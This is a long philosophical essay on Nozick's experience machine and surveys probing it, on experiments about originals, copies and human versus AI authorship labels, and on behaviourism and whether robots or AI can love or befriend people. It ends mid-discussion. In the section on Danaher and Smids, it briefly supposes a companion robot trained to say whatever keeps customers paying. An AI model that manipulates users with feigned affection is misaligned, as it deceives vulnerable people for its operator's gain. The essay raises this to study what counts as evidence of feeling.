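A shopper who insists on milk from untreated cows cares about how the milk was produced, even though she will never taste the difference. Robert Nozick thought that nearly everyone has preferences like this, about more than their own experience, and he devised a thought experiment to reveal them. In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) describes neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while you are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He asks whether you should plug in for life.

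You would choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While in the tank, you wouldn't know you were there. Nozick also tries to rule out some easy reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out for their sake. He sets aside the problem of who would service the machines if everyone used them, and suggests that a few moments of distress beforehand shouldn't put you off a lifetime of bliss.

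He expects you to refuse anyway, for three reasons:

1. We want to really write the novel or make the friend, so merely seeming to isn't enough. Sometimes the experience appeals to us only because we want to do the thing itself.
2. We want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick thinks there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave, kind or witty.
3. The machine confines us to a reality that people have made, so we lose any contact with a deeper one.

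Nozick then imagines machines that make up for what the first one lacks. A transformation machine turns you into whatever sort of person you would like to be. A result machine produces in the world any result that you would have produced. If you would have founded a hospital, the hospital exists and treats real patients. This satisfies someone who only wanted there to be a hospital, but not someone who wanted to found one. Nozick finds it most disturbing that these machines live our lives for us. His objection is to the process, and a climber could turn down a helicopter ride to the summit for the same reason.

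In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick made the offer more attractive. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and you forget that you plugged in. He also considered a version in which everyone you care about shares the same illusion. He thought this might be less objectionable than being alone in the tank, but still objectionable.

### From refusing to wanting more

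Nozick's argument about what people want has three steps:

1. The machine would give you any experiences you wanted.
2. Most people, when they imagine the offer, find that they would refuse it.
3. The best explanation is that they want something besides experiences.

Many philosophers add that what people want beyond experiences is good for them in itself, so hedonism is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites Dan Weijers's list of twenty-eight scholars who considered the refutation a success. Silverstein, who defends hedonism by tracing our attachment to the truth back to happiness, disputes only this added claim and accepts that people want more than experiences.

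The experiments cast doubt on the third step. If something else better explains why people refuse to plug in, their refusals are no longer good evidence that they want more than experiences.

### Telling people that they are already inside

In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed reversing the question by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard tried this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger comes to your door and explains that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine by mistake and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He apologises and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

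The participants were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. De Brigard varied what he told them about the real life awaiting them, with 24 students in each condition:

| Real life outside the machine | Chose to unplug |
|---|---|
| No description | 54% |
| A prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| A multimillionaire artist living in Monaco | 50% |

The prison result shows only that most people wouldn't choose reality however bad it was. Nozick never claimed they would, and he said he wasn't comparing the machine with dire alternatives such as torture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the 13 per cent figure as the result of reversing the thought experiment, but it comes from the prison condition alone.

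The Monaco condition is more interesting because half the students turned down a real life that came with great wealth. But that half was only 12 of 24 students, and a sample that small is compatible with a true figure anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 per cent. The results for the Monaco condition and the one with no description differed by a single student.

De Brigard's explanation is that people prefer the life they have been living, whether real or virtual. Psychologists call an irrational or inappropriate preference for leaving things as they are "status quo bias". For example, a driver might keep an old car when trading it in would be a better deal. The table below shows what each motive predicts.

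| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| **Now real** (Nozick's case) | Refuse the machine. Status quo bias and a wish for reality both predict this. | Plug in. A wish for pleasure alone predicts this. |
| **Now simulated** (De Brigard's case) | Remain in the machine. Status quo bias predicts this. | Unplug. A wish for reality predicts this. |

In the top row, a person who wants reality and a person who merely dislikes change both refuse, so Nozick's case can't tell them apart. In the bottom row they choose differently. (What a pleasure-seeker does there depends on how pleasant the real life would be.)

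Neither a wish for reality nor a dislike of change explains De Brigard's results on its own. Weijers put Nozick's original case to students in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 66 of 79, or 84 per cent, chose reality. When De Brigard's students knew nothing about the life outside, 54 per cent chose to unplug. That share should have been close to 84 per cent if the only motive were a wish for reality, and close to zero if it were dislike of change.

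Suppose, as a rough illustration, that people's starting point biases them equally in both directions. Then 69 per cent would choose reality without that bias, halfway between 84 and 54, and the bias shifts the share by 15 percentage points each way. In another version, De Brigard told students that their life outside was not at all like the one they had experienced, and 59 per cent stayed in the machine. Using that result, the unbiased share choosing reality falls to about 63 per cent and the shift rises to about 21 points. These figures are only suggestive, because the two researchers questioned different students about somewhat different machines. But on either calculation, status quo bias explains some of the refusals, and a majority would still choose reality without it.

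### Choosing for Boris

De Brigard's cases make the machine the status quo, so they don't remove status quo bias. Weijers tried to write a case with no status quo. In August 2012 he handed out surveys in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student responded to one of seven scenarios.

In the most elaborate scenario, a stranger called Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers told the students to assume that the machines always work perfectly and to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society. He then asked what would be best for Boris. About 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with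 16 per cent in Nozick's case.

The starting point explains only part of this large change. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of slides summarising these experiments, divides a total difference of 40 points into three parts: 16 from removing irrelevant features of Nozick's story, 12 from choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 from evening out the starting point. An earlier round of the experiment gave a similar estimate for the starting point. When Boris had already spent half his life in the machine, 75 of 124 students (60%) thought he should connect, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) when he hadn't.

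Weijers used a stranger because people may think more rationally about a choice when they are less involved in it. But this also changed the question. Nozick asks whether you would plug in, and your answer may reflect everything you care about, including things that do you no good. The students who advised Boris had to say what was best for him. Someone could refuse the machine for herself because she wants to do something useful with her life, and still think Boris would be better off inside, without being inconsistent or biased.

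About 45 per cent of the students chose reality for Boris, although the machine offered him a vastly more enjoyable life. Status quo bias does not easily explain those answers, because Boris had no single status quo to preserve.

Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the students who chose the machine may still have thought reality was good for Boris, but not as good as the extra pleasure. To test this, Rowland made the two lives equally happy and gave the new version to 81 paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Boris had now spent half his life in each place and had half his most enjoyable experiences in each. He would die unless he chose one of two new lives. Of the 81 participants, 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

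In this survey, Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as a severe flaw, but it matters less than it might because Rowland also asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. Hedonists forced to choose would also presumably have split about evenly between the two lives.

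The freebie problem that Weijers raised about the deceived businessman is more serious, since Boris didn't have to give anything up for reality either. Rowland's result therefore doesn't show how much people care about reality. To measure that, we need cases where people have to give something up for reality, much as Fuller would have to cut the price of his fuel-cell car to find out how much combustion is worth to Gal. Weijers's scenario is such a case. Together the two surveys suggest that most people put some value on reality, and that about half would give it up, at least on a stranger's behalf, for a much more enjoyable life.

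### A pill instead of a tank

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven suspected that people were rejecting the machine because its technology is invasive. In *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), they compared the machine with less disruptive devices, including a pill that produces pleasant experiences. While 29 per cent accepted the machine, 53 per cent accepted the pill.

The higher figure for the pill could reflect a dislike of the machine's tanks and electrodes, or an objection to losing contact with the real world. The pill makes people feel better without changing what they perceive, so someone who takes it still lives among real friends and can still write a real novel. A person who refuses the machine because she wants contact with reality could therefore accept the pill without contradicting herself. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need a pill that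 produced the machine's full illusion.

The 47 per cent who refused the pill may have had a different motive. A man who took it before a friend's funeral would feel cheerful, but he might prefer to feel sad because his friend has died. He would then be refusing a pleasant experience because it doesn't fit the facts, even though he would still know the facts if he took the pill.

### Bias or attachment?

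A preference for the life one has is a bias only if it is unreasonable, and the experiments don't establish that it is. Basil Smith argued in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011) that people who stay in De Brigard's machine want to keep particular things they value, such as the people they know. He tested a version that emphasised having to start life anew in reality, using a more varied group of participants from two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay. A student who turns down a life in Monaco might not want to leave her sister. If Chalmers is right about lifelong simulations, she would be right to think that she has a home in the machine to lose.

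In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers called the preference for things to stay the same irrational. He later took Smith's suggestion more seriously and tested the effect of relationships. The 2018 slides report that 42 per cent of 140 people on Mechanical Turk thought they should accept a permanent and vastly more enjoyable life in a machine. Weijers told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach, but that if they plugged in too, they would experience enhanced versions of these people. In this group, 68 per cent thought they should accept.

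Reality evidently appeals to people less when the people they love aren't in it. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, concludes that reality matters less than people do, and leaves open whether the wish to continue one's relationships is a bias. Leaving that open seems fair, but the comparison doesn't separate reality from people very well. In the first version, anyone who stays out of the machine keeps their real friends, while the machine offers only imitations. If they stay out for those friends, they are refusing an indistinguishable substitute, as Nozick would expect.

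Hedonism can also explain this result, because life outside would be much lonelier once everyone had gone, which would increase the machine's advantage in pleasure. The experiment changed both how life outside would feel and who would be in it, so we can't tell which change influenced people's choices.

### What a refusal shows

People might also refuse because they don't fully believe Nozick's assurance that the machine works. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused in Weijers's test of the original case gave reasons that conflicted with the story's assumptions. That is about 22 of the 66 students who refused. Even if all of them would have plugged in once reassured, 44 of the 79 students, or 56 per cent, would still have refused.

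Some of the remaining refusals are hard to classify. Weijers treated the answer that the machine seems "scary or unnatural" as a sign of an overactive imagination. But a person who calls it unnatural may be objecting that the machine's world is artificial, which is close to Nozick's third reason. Weijers also acknowledged that the reasons people give may not be what caused their choices, so it is risky to use those reasons to decide which answers to trust and which to discard.

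Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Guido Löhr (2018) found similar failures in the reasons of 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople. Some of the philosophers mentioned duties, such as those to a husband and son, although Nozick had tried to remove that worry by letting everyone plug in. A father who stays out because his son needs him wants something besides his own experience, since he wants his son to be looked after. But he may not value contact with reality for its own sake, and might happily plug in if his son were safe.

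De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion to the possible explanations and points out that people find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. Risk aversion is plausible when plugging in is permanent. Second Life is a weaker parallel, because its users know they are in a virtual environment and spend time there with other real people. Their contentment is limited evidence about whether a person would want to be alone in a tank without knowing it.

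So the percentages are poor evidence that nearly everyone rejects the machine because they want reality. But the claim that people only ever want experiences is about everybody, so it is false if even some people understand the offer, believe the machine would work, and refuse because they want to do real things or know real people. Given how many refusals each alternative explanation leaves unexplained, it would be surprising if there were no such people. Accepting the machine doesn't show that someone wants only experiences, since they may also want reality but want pleasure more.

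People's refusal to plug in doesn't show that they would be better off outside the machine. Likewise, most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that a person who doesn't value it is making a mistake. Nozick saw that the desire alone couldn't support his argument. In 1989 he wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. A hedonist will reply that we desire it for some other reason, and counting refusals won't show which explanation is right.

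The surveys also don't show whether the machine gives a particular person what he wants. A man who wanted to write a great novel doesn't write one in the machine, even if he freely chose to plug in because he wanted happiness more than the novel.

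## Originals, copies and labels: experiments on identical things

Someone who plugs into Nozick's machine gives up their friends and plans along with their contact with reality, so people may refuse for many reasons. A cleaner experiment would change only one thing. Researchers could give two groups the same poem, tell one group that a person wrote it and the other that a computer did, and ask everyone how much they like it. If they assign people at random, the groups will be alike on average, so any reliable difference in the ratings must come from what people believe about the poem's origin.

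Write *R*(*a*, *b*) for the average rating of a text when its author is really *a* and readers believe that it is *b*. The experiment measures

*R*(*a*, human) − *R*(*a*, computer),

with the same real author *a* in both terms. Psychologists first used this method on objects, with stories about copying in place of labels.

### A machine that copies blankets

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed young children a scientific-looking machine that could supposedly copy anything. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* explains that the machine was a conjurer's cabinet and an accomplice slipped the replicas in from behind a screen. According to the journalist Jonah Lehrer, quoted in Glenn's *Significant Objects Meme (18)* (2010), 43 children aged three to six took part. When the machine "copied"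 an ordinary toy, a stretchy man, the children chose the duplicate 62 per cent of the time.

Many of the children had also brought an attachment object, such as the blanket or soft toy they slept with. According to Women's Health Today's *the comfort of childhood toys and attachment* (2017), four of the strongly attached children refused to let the machine copy their object. Of the 18 who agreed, 13 rejected the copy, so only 5 of 22 accepted one. The university's account gives a slightly higher share who refused copying, a quarter.

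The children accepted replacements for a favourite toy more readily than for an attachment object, so ownership alone doesn't explain their choices. But a child who can't sleep without her blanket has more to lose if the copy smells wrong, so even a slight doubt about the machine could make her refuse. Hood and Bloom's second study avoids this problem because it used objects the children didn't rely on for comfort. The children often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II above its copy, but they didn't do so with a different kind of valuable object.

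### The artist's idea and the artist's hand

George Newman and Bloom asked why adults value original artworks more than duplicates. *Art and authenticity* (2012) reports five experiments that used imaginary cases to test two explanations. People might value the original as a unique creative act, or because the artist touched it. Psychologists call the second idea "contagion", meaning that some quality of a person passes into an object through contact.

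One experiment used two very similar landscape paintings. Some participants read that the second artist had seen the first painting and deliberately made one like it. Others read that the two artists had painted the same scene without knowing of each other. The paintings look equally alike in both stories, and an artist touched each of them, but the second painting is a copy only in the first story. If people rate it lower in that story, they are responding to its lack of originality. The British Psychological Society concludes from the research that both explanations are partly right.

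The difference matters because a preference for an original composition is about a historical fact, whereas one based on contagion may rest on a mistake, like the belief that a grandfather's courage has passed into his watch. Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011) found in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects* that contagion was the critical factor in how people valued celebrities' possessions, though market demand also played a role. So correcting people's beliefs may remove some of the extra value they place on originals.

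Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a later study by Newman in which 37 undergraduates read about a student who makes an artwork or a tool. Someone makes an exact duplicate, and the original is then destroyed. Participants were less inclined to see the duplicate as continuing the original if it was an artwork than if it was a tool. They were more inclined to see a duplicate artwork that way if the artist had made it himself.

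In *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (2014), Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues asked 241 American and Indian adults to imagine a machine that makes perfect copies. Each participant valued one original object and its copy. Some of the objects had a connection to a person and others did not. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and average three answers: the estimated price as a share of the original's market value, how much the participant would like to own the object, and whether it belongs in a museum.

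| Object | US: original / copy | India: original / copy |
|---|---|---|
| Painting by a famous artist | 76 / 39 | 70 / 57 |
| John F. Kennedy's sweater | 79 / 29 | 60 / 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 / 44 | 73 / 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 / 49 | 76 / 44 |

Both groups clearly preferred the real bone and the real rock, which no famous person had made or worn. A preference for originals therefore doesn't require a belief in contagion from a person. The Americans favoured the original painting and sweater much more strongly than the Indians did, and the difference between the Indians' two scores for the sweater was small enough to be due to chance. When Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 609 people and changed the sweater's owner to the participant's favourite living celebrity, the Indians valued the original more than the copy, but by a smaller margin than the Americans.

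### The same kind of reply from a person or a machine

Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and others applied the method to sympathy. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) summarises their nine studies, in which more than 6,000 people took part. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, describes one with 725 participants:

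1. The researchers told each participant that either an AI or another participant would reply to them.
2. The participant described a recent emotional experience.
3. They waited 60 seconds while their supposed partner wrote.
4. An AI wrote the reply in every case, and the participant rated how empathic it was.

The replies differed in wording because each responded to a different story, but the same AI wrote them all from the same instructions. People who thought a person had written to them gave higher ratings, by a modest 0.34 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time. Zhao repeated the study with a different AI model and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations among the 272 people she kept in the analysis.

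*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* varied the real author as well as the label, using replies that doctors and a chatbot had written to medical questions. Readers rated the chatbot's replies as more empathetic than the doctors' under either label, and they rated replies from both sources higher when these were labelled as a doctor's. The chatbot's replies scored highest when they were falsely labelled as a doctor's. Readers preferred the chatbot's wording, which differed from the doctors', so the result doesn't show that they detected the hidden process.

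People also seem willing to wait for a human reply. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants in Rubin's research would wait days or weeks for one when a chatbot could have answered at once. This is better evidence of a preference than a rating, because waiting means giving up an immediate answer. But they may have expected the human reply to be better.

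In the first study of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined 20 painful situations, such as a father's sudden death. Each time, they chose a reply from one of two decks, truthfully marked "HUMAN" and "AI", which let them find out how good each kind of reply was. They chose the human deck more often, but rated the replies higher when they chose the AI deck.

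This is some evidence that people prefer human authorship to a better text, but it is limited because the AI ratings came from occasions when people had chosen the AI, and those people may have liked AI more to begin with. People also made some of the choices before they had seen enough replies to compare the two decks. The evidence would be stronger if people kept choosing humans after seeing that the AI's replies were better.

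### When the label makes little difference

Labels don't always change how much people like something. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each reader one of two very short AI-written stories and attributed it to a human, to an AI or to nobody. Among the 254 readers in the analysis, the average scores on a seven-point scale were 4.72 for "human", 4.52 for "AI" and 4.37 for no label. These differences could easily be due to chance.

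The result conflicts with Rubin's less than it seems to. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the true gap between the "human" and "AI" labels somewhere from 0.2 points in the AI's favour to 0.6 against it. An effect as large as the one in Rubin's study would be about 0.5 points here, so the experiment was too small to rule it out.

The labels did affect how long readers thought the story had taken to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes if a human was named as its author and 6 minutes if an AI was. Readers who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who thought an AI had written it. Causation could run either way, since someone who enjoys a story may assume it took longer to write.

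*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) reports that listeners gave music an average liking score of 3.15 when its label said it came from a soundtrack, 2.87 when the label said AI, and 2.89 when there was no label. The AI label therefore made almost no difference compared with no label. Listeners may have been responding to the idea of a professional soundtrack rather than to the absence of a human composer. The labels made no difference to how emotionally intense people found the music.

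*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also describes a contrary result, from an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes. They benefited emotionally and in other ways whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI. An AI companion might therefore comfort someone who knows it is an AI. But if that person wanted a friend who cares about them, being comforted doesn't show whether they have one.

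### What a lower rating might mean

People who rate the "AI" version lower may be using the label to judge quality, rather than wanting human authorship for its own sake. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same medical advice as less reliable when they thought an AI had been involved, but no harder to understand. Readers can tell whether advice is clear, but most can't check whether it is correct, so they have a reason to consider its source. A patient who prefers a doctor's advice for this reason has an instrumental preference, and would presumably switch if the AI proved more accurate.

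Empathy ratings are also hard to interpret, because someone who doesn't mind who wrote a reply may still rate it lower after learning that a machine wrote it. If they think that only a being with feelings can show empathy, the lower rating accurately reports how empathic they think the reply was.

People may prefer a valuable original because of its price. Kennedy's sweater would sell for more than its copy at auction, so even someone with no interest in Kennedy has a reason to prefer it. Gjersoe and colleagues asked participants how much they would like to own each object and what it was worth, but combining the answers doesn't separate the two motives. In their second experiment, they asked only about money.

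Disapproval could also lower ratings. A reader might mark down a story in protest because she thinks AI companies mistreat writers. Todasco and Cesare found that people who were more positive about AI were much more willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written. This could reflect disapproval or different expectations about quality.

### Loving a picture without knowing who made it

Even a perfect label experiment would measure only the effects of people's beliefs. If we change *a*, the real author, but keep the words and the readers' beliefs the same, we shouldn't expect the ratings to change, because nothing that could influence the readers has changed. The real author could still matter to what readers want, but ratings can't show whether a preference has been satisfied without the person knowing.

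Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a public online test in which 11,123 people guessed which of 50 pictures a human had made. AI had made 26 of them. The median score was 60 per cent, not far above guessing. Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80 per cent of these people thought a human had made it. If they wanted their favourite to be a person's work, as people who loathe AI art might, they didn't get what they wanted, and they couldn't tell from their enjoyment.

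The same test shows why experimenters should assign the labels themselves instead of asking people to guess. Respondents were 22 percentage points more likely to judge that a person had made a picture when it was their favourite, after allowing for how human the picture looked to everyone and how often each respondent said "human". People may like a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may assume a person made it because they like it, and we can't tell which from guesses alone.

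### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment could use a potter's mug and an exact copy from a machine:

1. People use both mugs for a week without knowing which is which, so they can judge the quality for themselves.
2. The experimenter reveals the origins and lets them keep one mug, on condition that they never sell it or show it to anyone. This removes resale value and showing off.
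3. Both mugs already exist, and neither maker will receive any money, so a choice doesn't reward a process that someone disapproves of.
4. People say how much they would pay to keep one mug instead of the other.

If people still paid more for the potter's mug, that would be much better evidence of a terminal preference than a low rating is. Parts of this test have already been done. Chen and colleagues mention an experiment in which people rated an image without knowing who made it, then rated it lower when they learned that an AI had.

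But the premium could still be for the pleasure of *believing* that the potter made the mug. To separate the belief from the fact, the experimenter could offer the person a choice between two packages. In package A, she gets the potter's mug, but the experimenter will say it is the copy. In package B, she gets the copy, but the experimenter will say it is the potter's.

She would see through this if she remembered her choice and knew that it had counted. So the experimenter tells her beforehand that her choice will count only one time in twenty. Otherwise a coin decides which mug she gets, and the experimenter truthfully tells her which one it is. She never learns whether her choice counted. If she chose B and then hears that she has the potter's mug, this is about 90 per cent likely to be true, so she can reasonably believe it.

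This resembles the choice of the mother who could buy either real life insurance or a worthless policy with a pill to make her forget. Someone who wants only the pleasant belief should choose B. If she chooses A, she accepts that she will probably think she has the copy, which suggests that she wants the potter to have made her mug whether or not she can enjoy knowing it. Choosing B would be harder to interpret, because she might also want the potter to have made her mug but want the pleasant belief more.

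## When the hidden process is a mind

Someone who wants to be loved largely wants another person to have a certain state of mind, so if they get only the behaviour of a loving person, they may have missed nearly everything they wanted. By contrast, someone who wants the potter's mug and unknowingly gets the machine's copy still has a good mug.

William James imagined an "automatic sweetheart" in a footnote to *The Meaning of Truth* (1909). She is a body without a soul that nobody could distinguish from a living woman, and she laughs, talks, blushes and nurses her lover as tactfully as if she had feelings. James asked whether anyone would regard her as a full equivalent and answered, "Certainly not". He thought that people crave inward sympathy and recognition above all, and value kind treatment mainly as an expression of the consciousness they believe is behind it.

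James wrote the footnote to correct a claim he had made in a lecture, that "God" and "matter" might mean the same thing if the two ideas had the same future consequences. He saw the flaw as soon as he had given the talk. A universe in which matter did everything God does would be unsatisfying in the same way as the sweetheart, because most people want a God who recognises them inwardly and judges them with sympathy. He concluded that for most people God remains "the truer hypothesis".

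That last step is hard to accept, because a lonely man's craving for sympathy is evidence of what he wants but doesn't make it any likelier that his sweetheart has feelings. James is more careful in the chapter itself, where he answers critics who thought pragmatists would call any satisfying belief true. He says that if the reality were missing, he would call the beliefs that remained false, however satisfying they were. By that standard, a man who happily believes that the automaton loves him is wrong, and his desire to be loved is unfulfilled.

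James attributes the craving to egoism, but a man in love usually also wants his sweetheart to be happy. The automaton can smile, but it can't enjoy anything, so this preference goes unfulfilled too. *On desiring subjective states (post 3 of 3)* quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on a similar case. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where no one ever saw them, because everything he values involves people and their experiences at some point.

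### Mind as behaviour

Edgar Singer, who began his career as James's assistant, held a theory of mind which implies that the automatic sweetheart lacks nothing. In *Mind as an Observable Object* (1911), he said that consciousness *is* behaviour, not something we infer from it. More exactly, as Dennen quotes him, our belief in consciousness is "an expectation of probable behavior based on an observation of actual behavior". Further observation can confirm or refute that belief. Singer also held that a question of fact is meaningless if no experiment could answer it.

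On this view, a man who suspects that his sweetheart has no soul can only mean that she may one day behave differently. If he is certain that she never will, his suspicion has no content. Much ordinary doubt fits this view. People who start to wonder whether they are loved have usually noticed something, such as a stifled yawn, and they look for more signs.

The theory also works for some cases of deception. Singer counts "virtual behavior", the behavior we would have reason to expect if we tried certain experiments. A man who married for money would leave if the money ran out. On Singer's theory, he doesn't love his wife, even if the money lasts and he stays charming until he dies.

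A more thorough pretender is a harder case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes Hilary Putnam's imaginary people who, for ideological reasons, suppress every sign of pain by an effort of will. They are in pain but have no disposition to show it. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that we can also imagine perfect pretenders, who are disposed to behave exactly as if they were in pain but don't feel any.

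Suppose a man promised his wife's dying father that he would always treat her lovingly, and he would never break a promise, even to save his life. Her company bores him, but nothing that could happen would make him show it. Some people would call such devotion love, and it satisfies his wife's preference if she wanted only a husband she could rely on. But if she wanted him to enjoy being with her, her preference is not satisfied. We can understand what is missing even though nothing he would ever do would reveal it.

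Singer might reply that the boredom is behaviour too. The psychologist M. F. Washburn asked him what he would do with a person who does nothing because he is thinking. Singer answered that he would look for movements too slight to notice, starting with the tongue and the eyes. Dennen compares this to F. J. McGuigan's later proposal for a thought-reading machine. McGuigan wanted to record which muscles move when people say particular words, then detect much fainter movements in the same muscles when people think those words.

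Counting events inside the body makes Singer's theory more plausible, but it also makes the theory compatible with much of what James wanted to say. An experimenter could open up the sweetheart and find clockwork instead of a brain. Singer's criterion rules out a difference only if it could have no measurable effect, and this difference has many. His objection applies instead to a sweetheart who matches a loving woman atom for atom and lacks only a soul, a being philosophers now call a zombie. It is unclear from James's description which sweetheart he had in mind, but people who worry about being loved by a machine are usually worried about the clockwork one.

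Finding clockwork inside the sweetheart wouldn't quite settle whether she feels anything, though. Singer thought the only way to learn what one organism feels is to study others like it and draw a statistical conclusion. We would obviously compare a woman with other people. But the sweetheart behaves like a person and is built like a clock, so her lover still needs to know whether to compare her with people or with clocks.

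### Robots as friends

The legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher defends a modern version of behaviourism. *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) is about the best kind of friendship Aristotle described, in which friends admire each other and wish each other well for the other's own sake. One objection is that a robot may act as if it wished you well but has no wishes. Danaher replies that you have no direct access to a human friend's wishes either. You trust your friend because of how they have consistently behaved over a long time, and a robot that behaved the same way would give you the same grounds to trust it.

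*Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020) extends the argument to moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count morally for their own sake. Danaher calls the view "ethical behaviourism", and it runs roughly as follows:

1. If a robot behaves in roughly the same ways as a being that most people agree has significant moral status, we ought to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots could come to behave in those ways.
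3. So it could be right to give robots significant moral status.

Danaher allows that moral status may depend on something inner, such as the capacity to suffer. He claims only that behaviour is enough to justify us in ascribing that status. So even if he is right, a man can have excellent grounds for thinking that a robot is his friend and still be mistaken, just as Gal would have excellent grounds for believing that the disguised car burned gasoline when it didn't.

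Jilles Smids disputes the claim about grounds in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020). He argues that the best version of Danaher's view infers feelings from behaviour because feelings best explain the behaviour. But the best explanation depends on what else we know, including how and why a robot's designers built it and how its construction compares with ours. Suppose a company trains a companion robot to say whatever keeps customers paying. If the robot says "I missed you", its training is enough to explain the remark, whether or not it missed anyone.

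Danaher could answer that natural selection shaped human affection because it helped our ancestors raise children, and nobody concludes from this that parents don't love their children. That is a fair point, since a process that selects for useful behaviour can also produce real feelings. But each of us knows from our own case that affectionate behaviour can come with affection, and other people have brains much like ours. We know of no such case among robots. Smids therefore seems right that two beings can behave alike without giving us equally good evidence of love. People who rate a sympathetic reply lower because they think an AI wrote it may be relying on similar background knowledge.

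Ethical behaviourism may still be a sensible rule for how to treat robots, because being cruel to something that can feel is usually worse than being considerate to something that can't. But in a friendship, the man also wants the robot to care about *him*, and his good reasons for treating it kindly don't show that it does.

### A machine with every answer ready

If loving behaviour could come only from a mind, the sweetheart's lover would have no reason to worry that the sweetheart lacked one. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine meant to show that something mindless could at least produce a loving person's conversation. He was arguing against the idea behind Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and tries to tell whether it is a person. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a behaviourist will accept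 "whatever works" to connect the judge's questions to the answers.

Block's machine works like this:

1. Its programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in, say, an hour.
2. They keep the ones in which the machine's side makes sense. To make the replies consistent, they might ask what a particular person would say, such as an aunt of theirs.
3. When the judge types a first line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the line that comes next.
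4. When the judge answers, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and carries on in the same way.

The machine would do as well as the aunt in any test of that length, but it only looks things up. Block thought it was about as intelligent as a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

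The list would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 20 words is

10,000²⁰ = (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰,

which is about the number of atoms that physicists estimate there are in the observable universe. Twenty words take roughly eight seconds to say.

This overstates what the machine needs, because most of those strings are gibberish and it needs only one reply to each thing the judge might type. Suppose the judge contributes half the words, and only ten words could sensibly come next at each point. A 20-word exchange then needs about 10¹⁰ entries, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. But each further word from the judge multiplies the number of entries by ten. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, 4,500 of them the judge's, so the machine would need about 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ entries, which is more than anything in our universe could store.

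Block knew that nobody could build the machine, but he was arguing about what intelligence is, so it only had to be possible in principle. That seems enough against someone who says that having a mind just *is* being disposed to give sensible answers. It is a much weaker objection to Danaher, who is talking about evidence. If a lookup table that size can't exist, an hour of good conversation is strong evidence that something else is producing the answers.

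The size of Block's table helps to show that there is thought behind a long conversation, but not that there is love. A confidence trickster keeps track of what he has said, works out what his victim wants to hear, and says it. He is certainly thinking, but he doesn't love her. A machine might do something similar without feeling anything, and it wouldn't need an impossibly large table.

### Where the table came from

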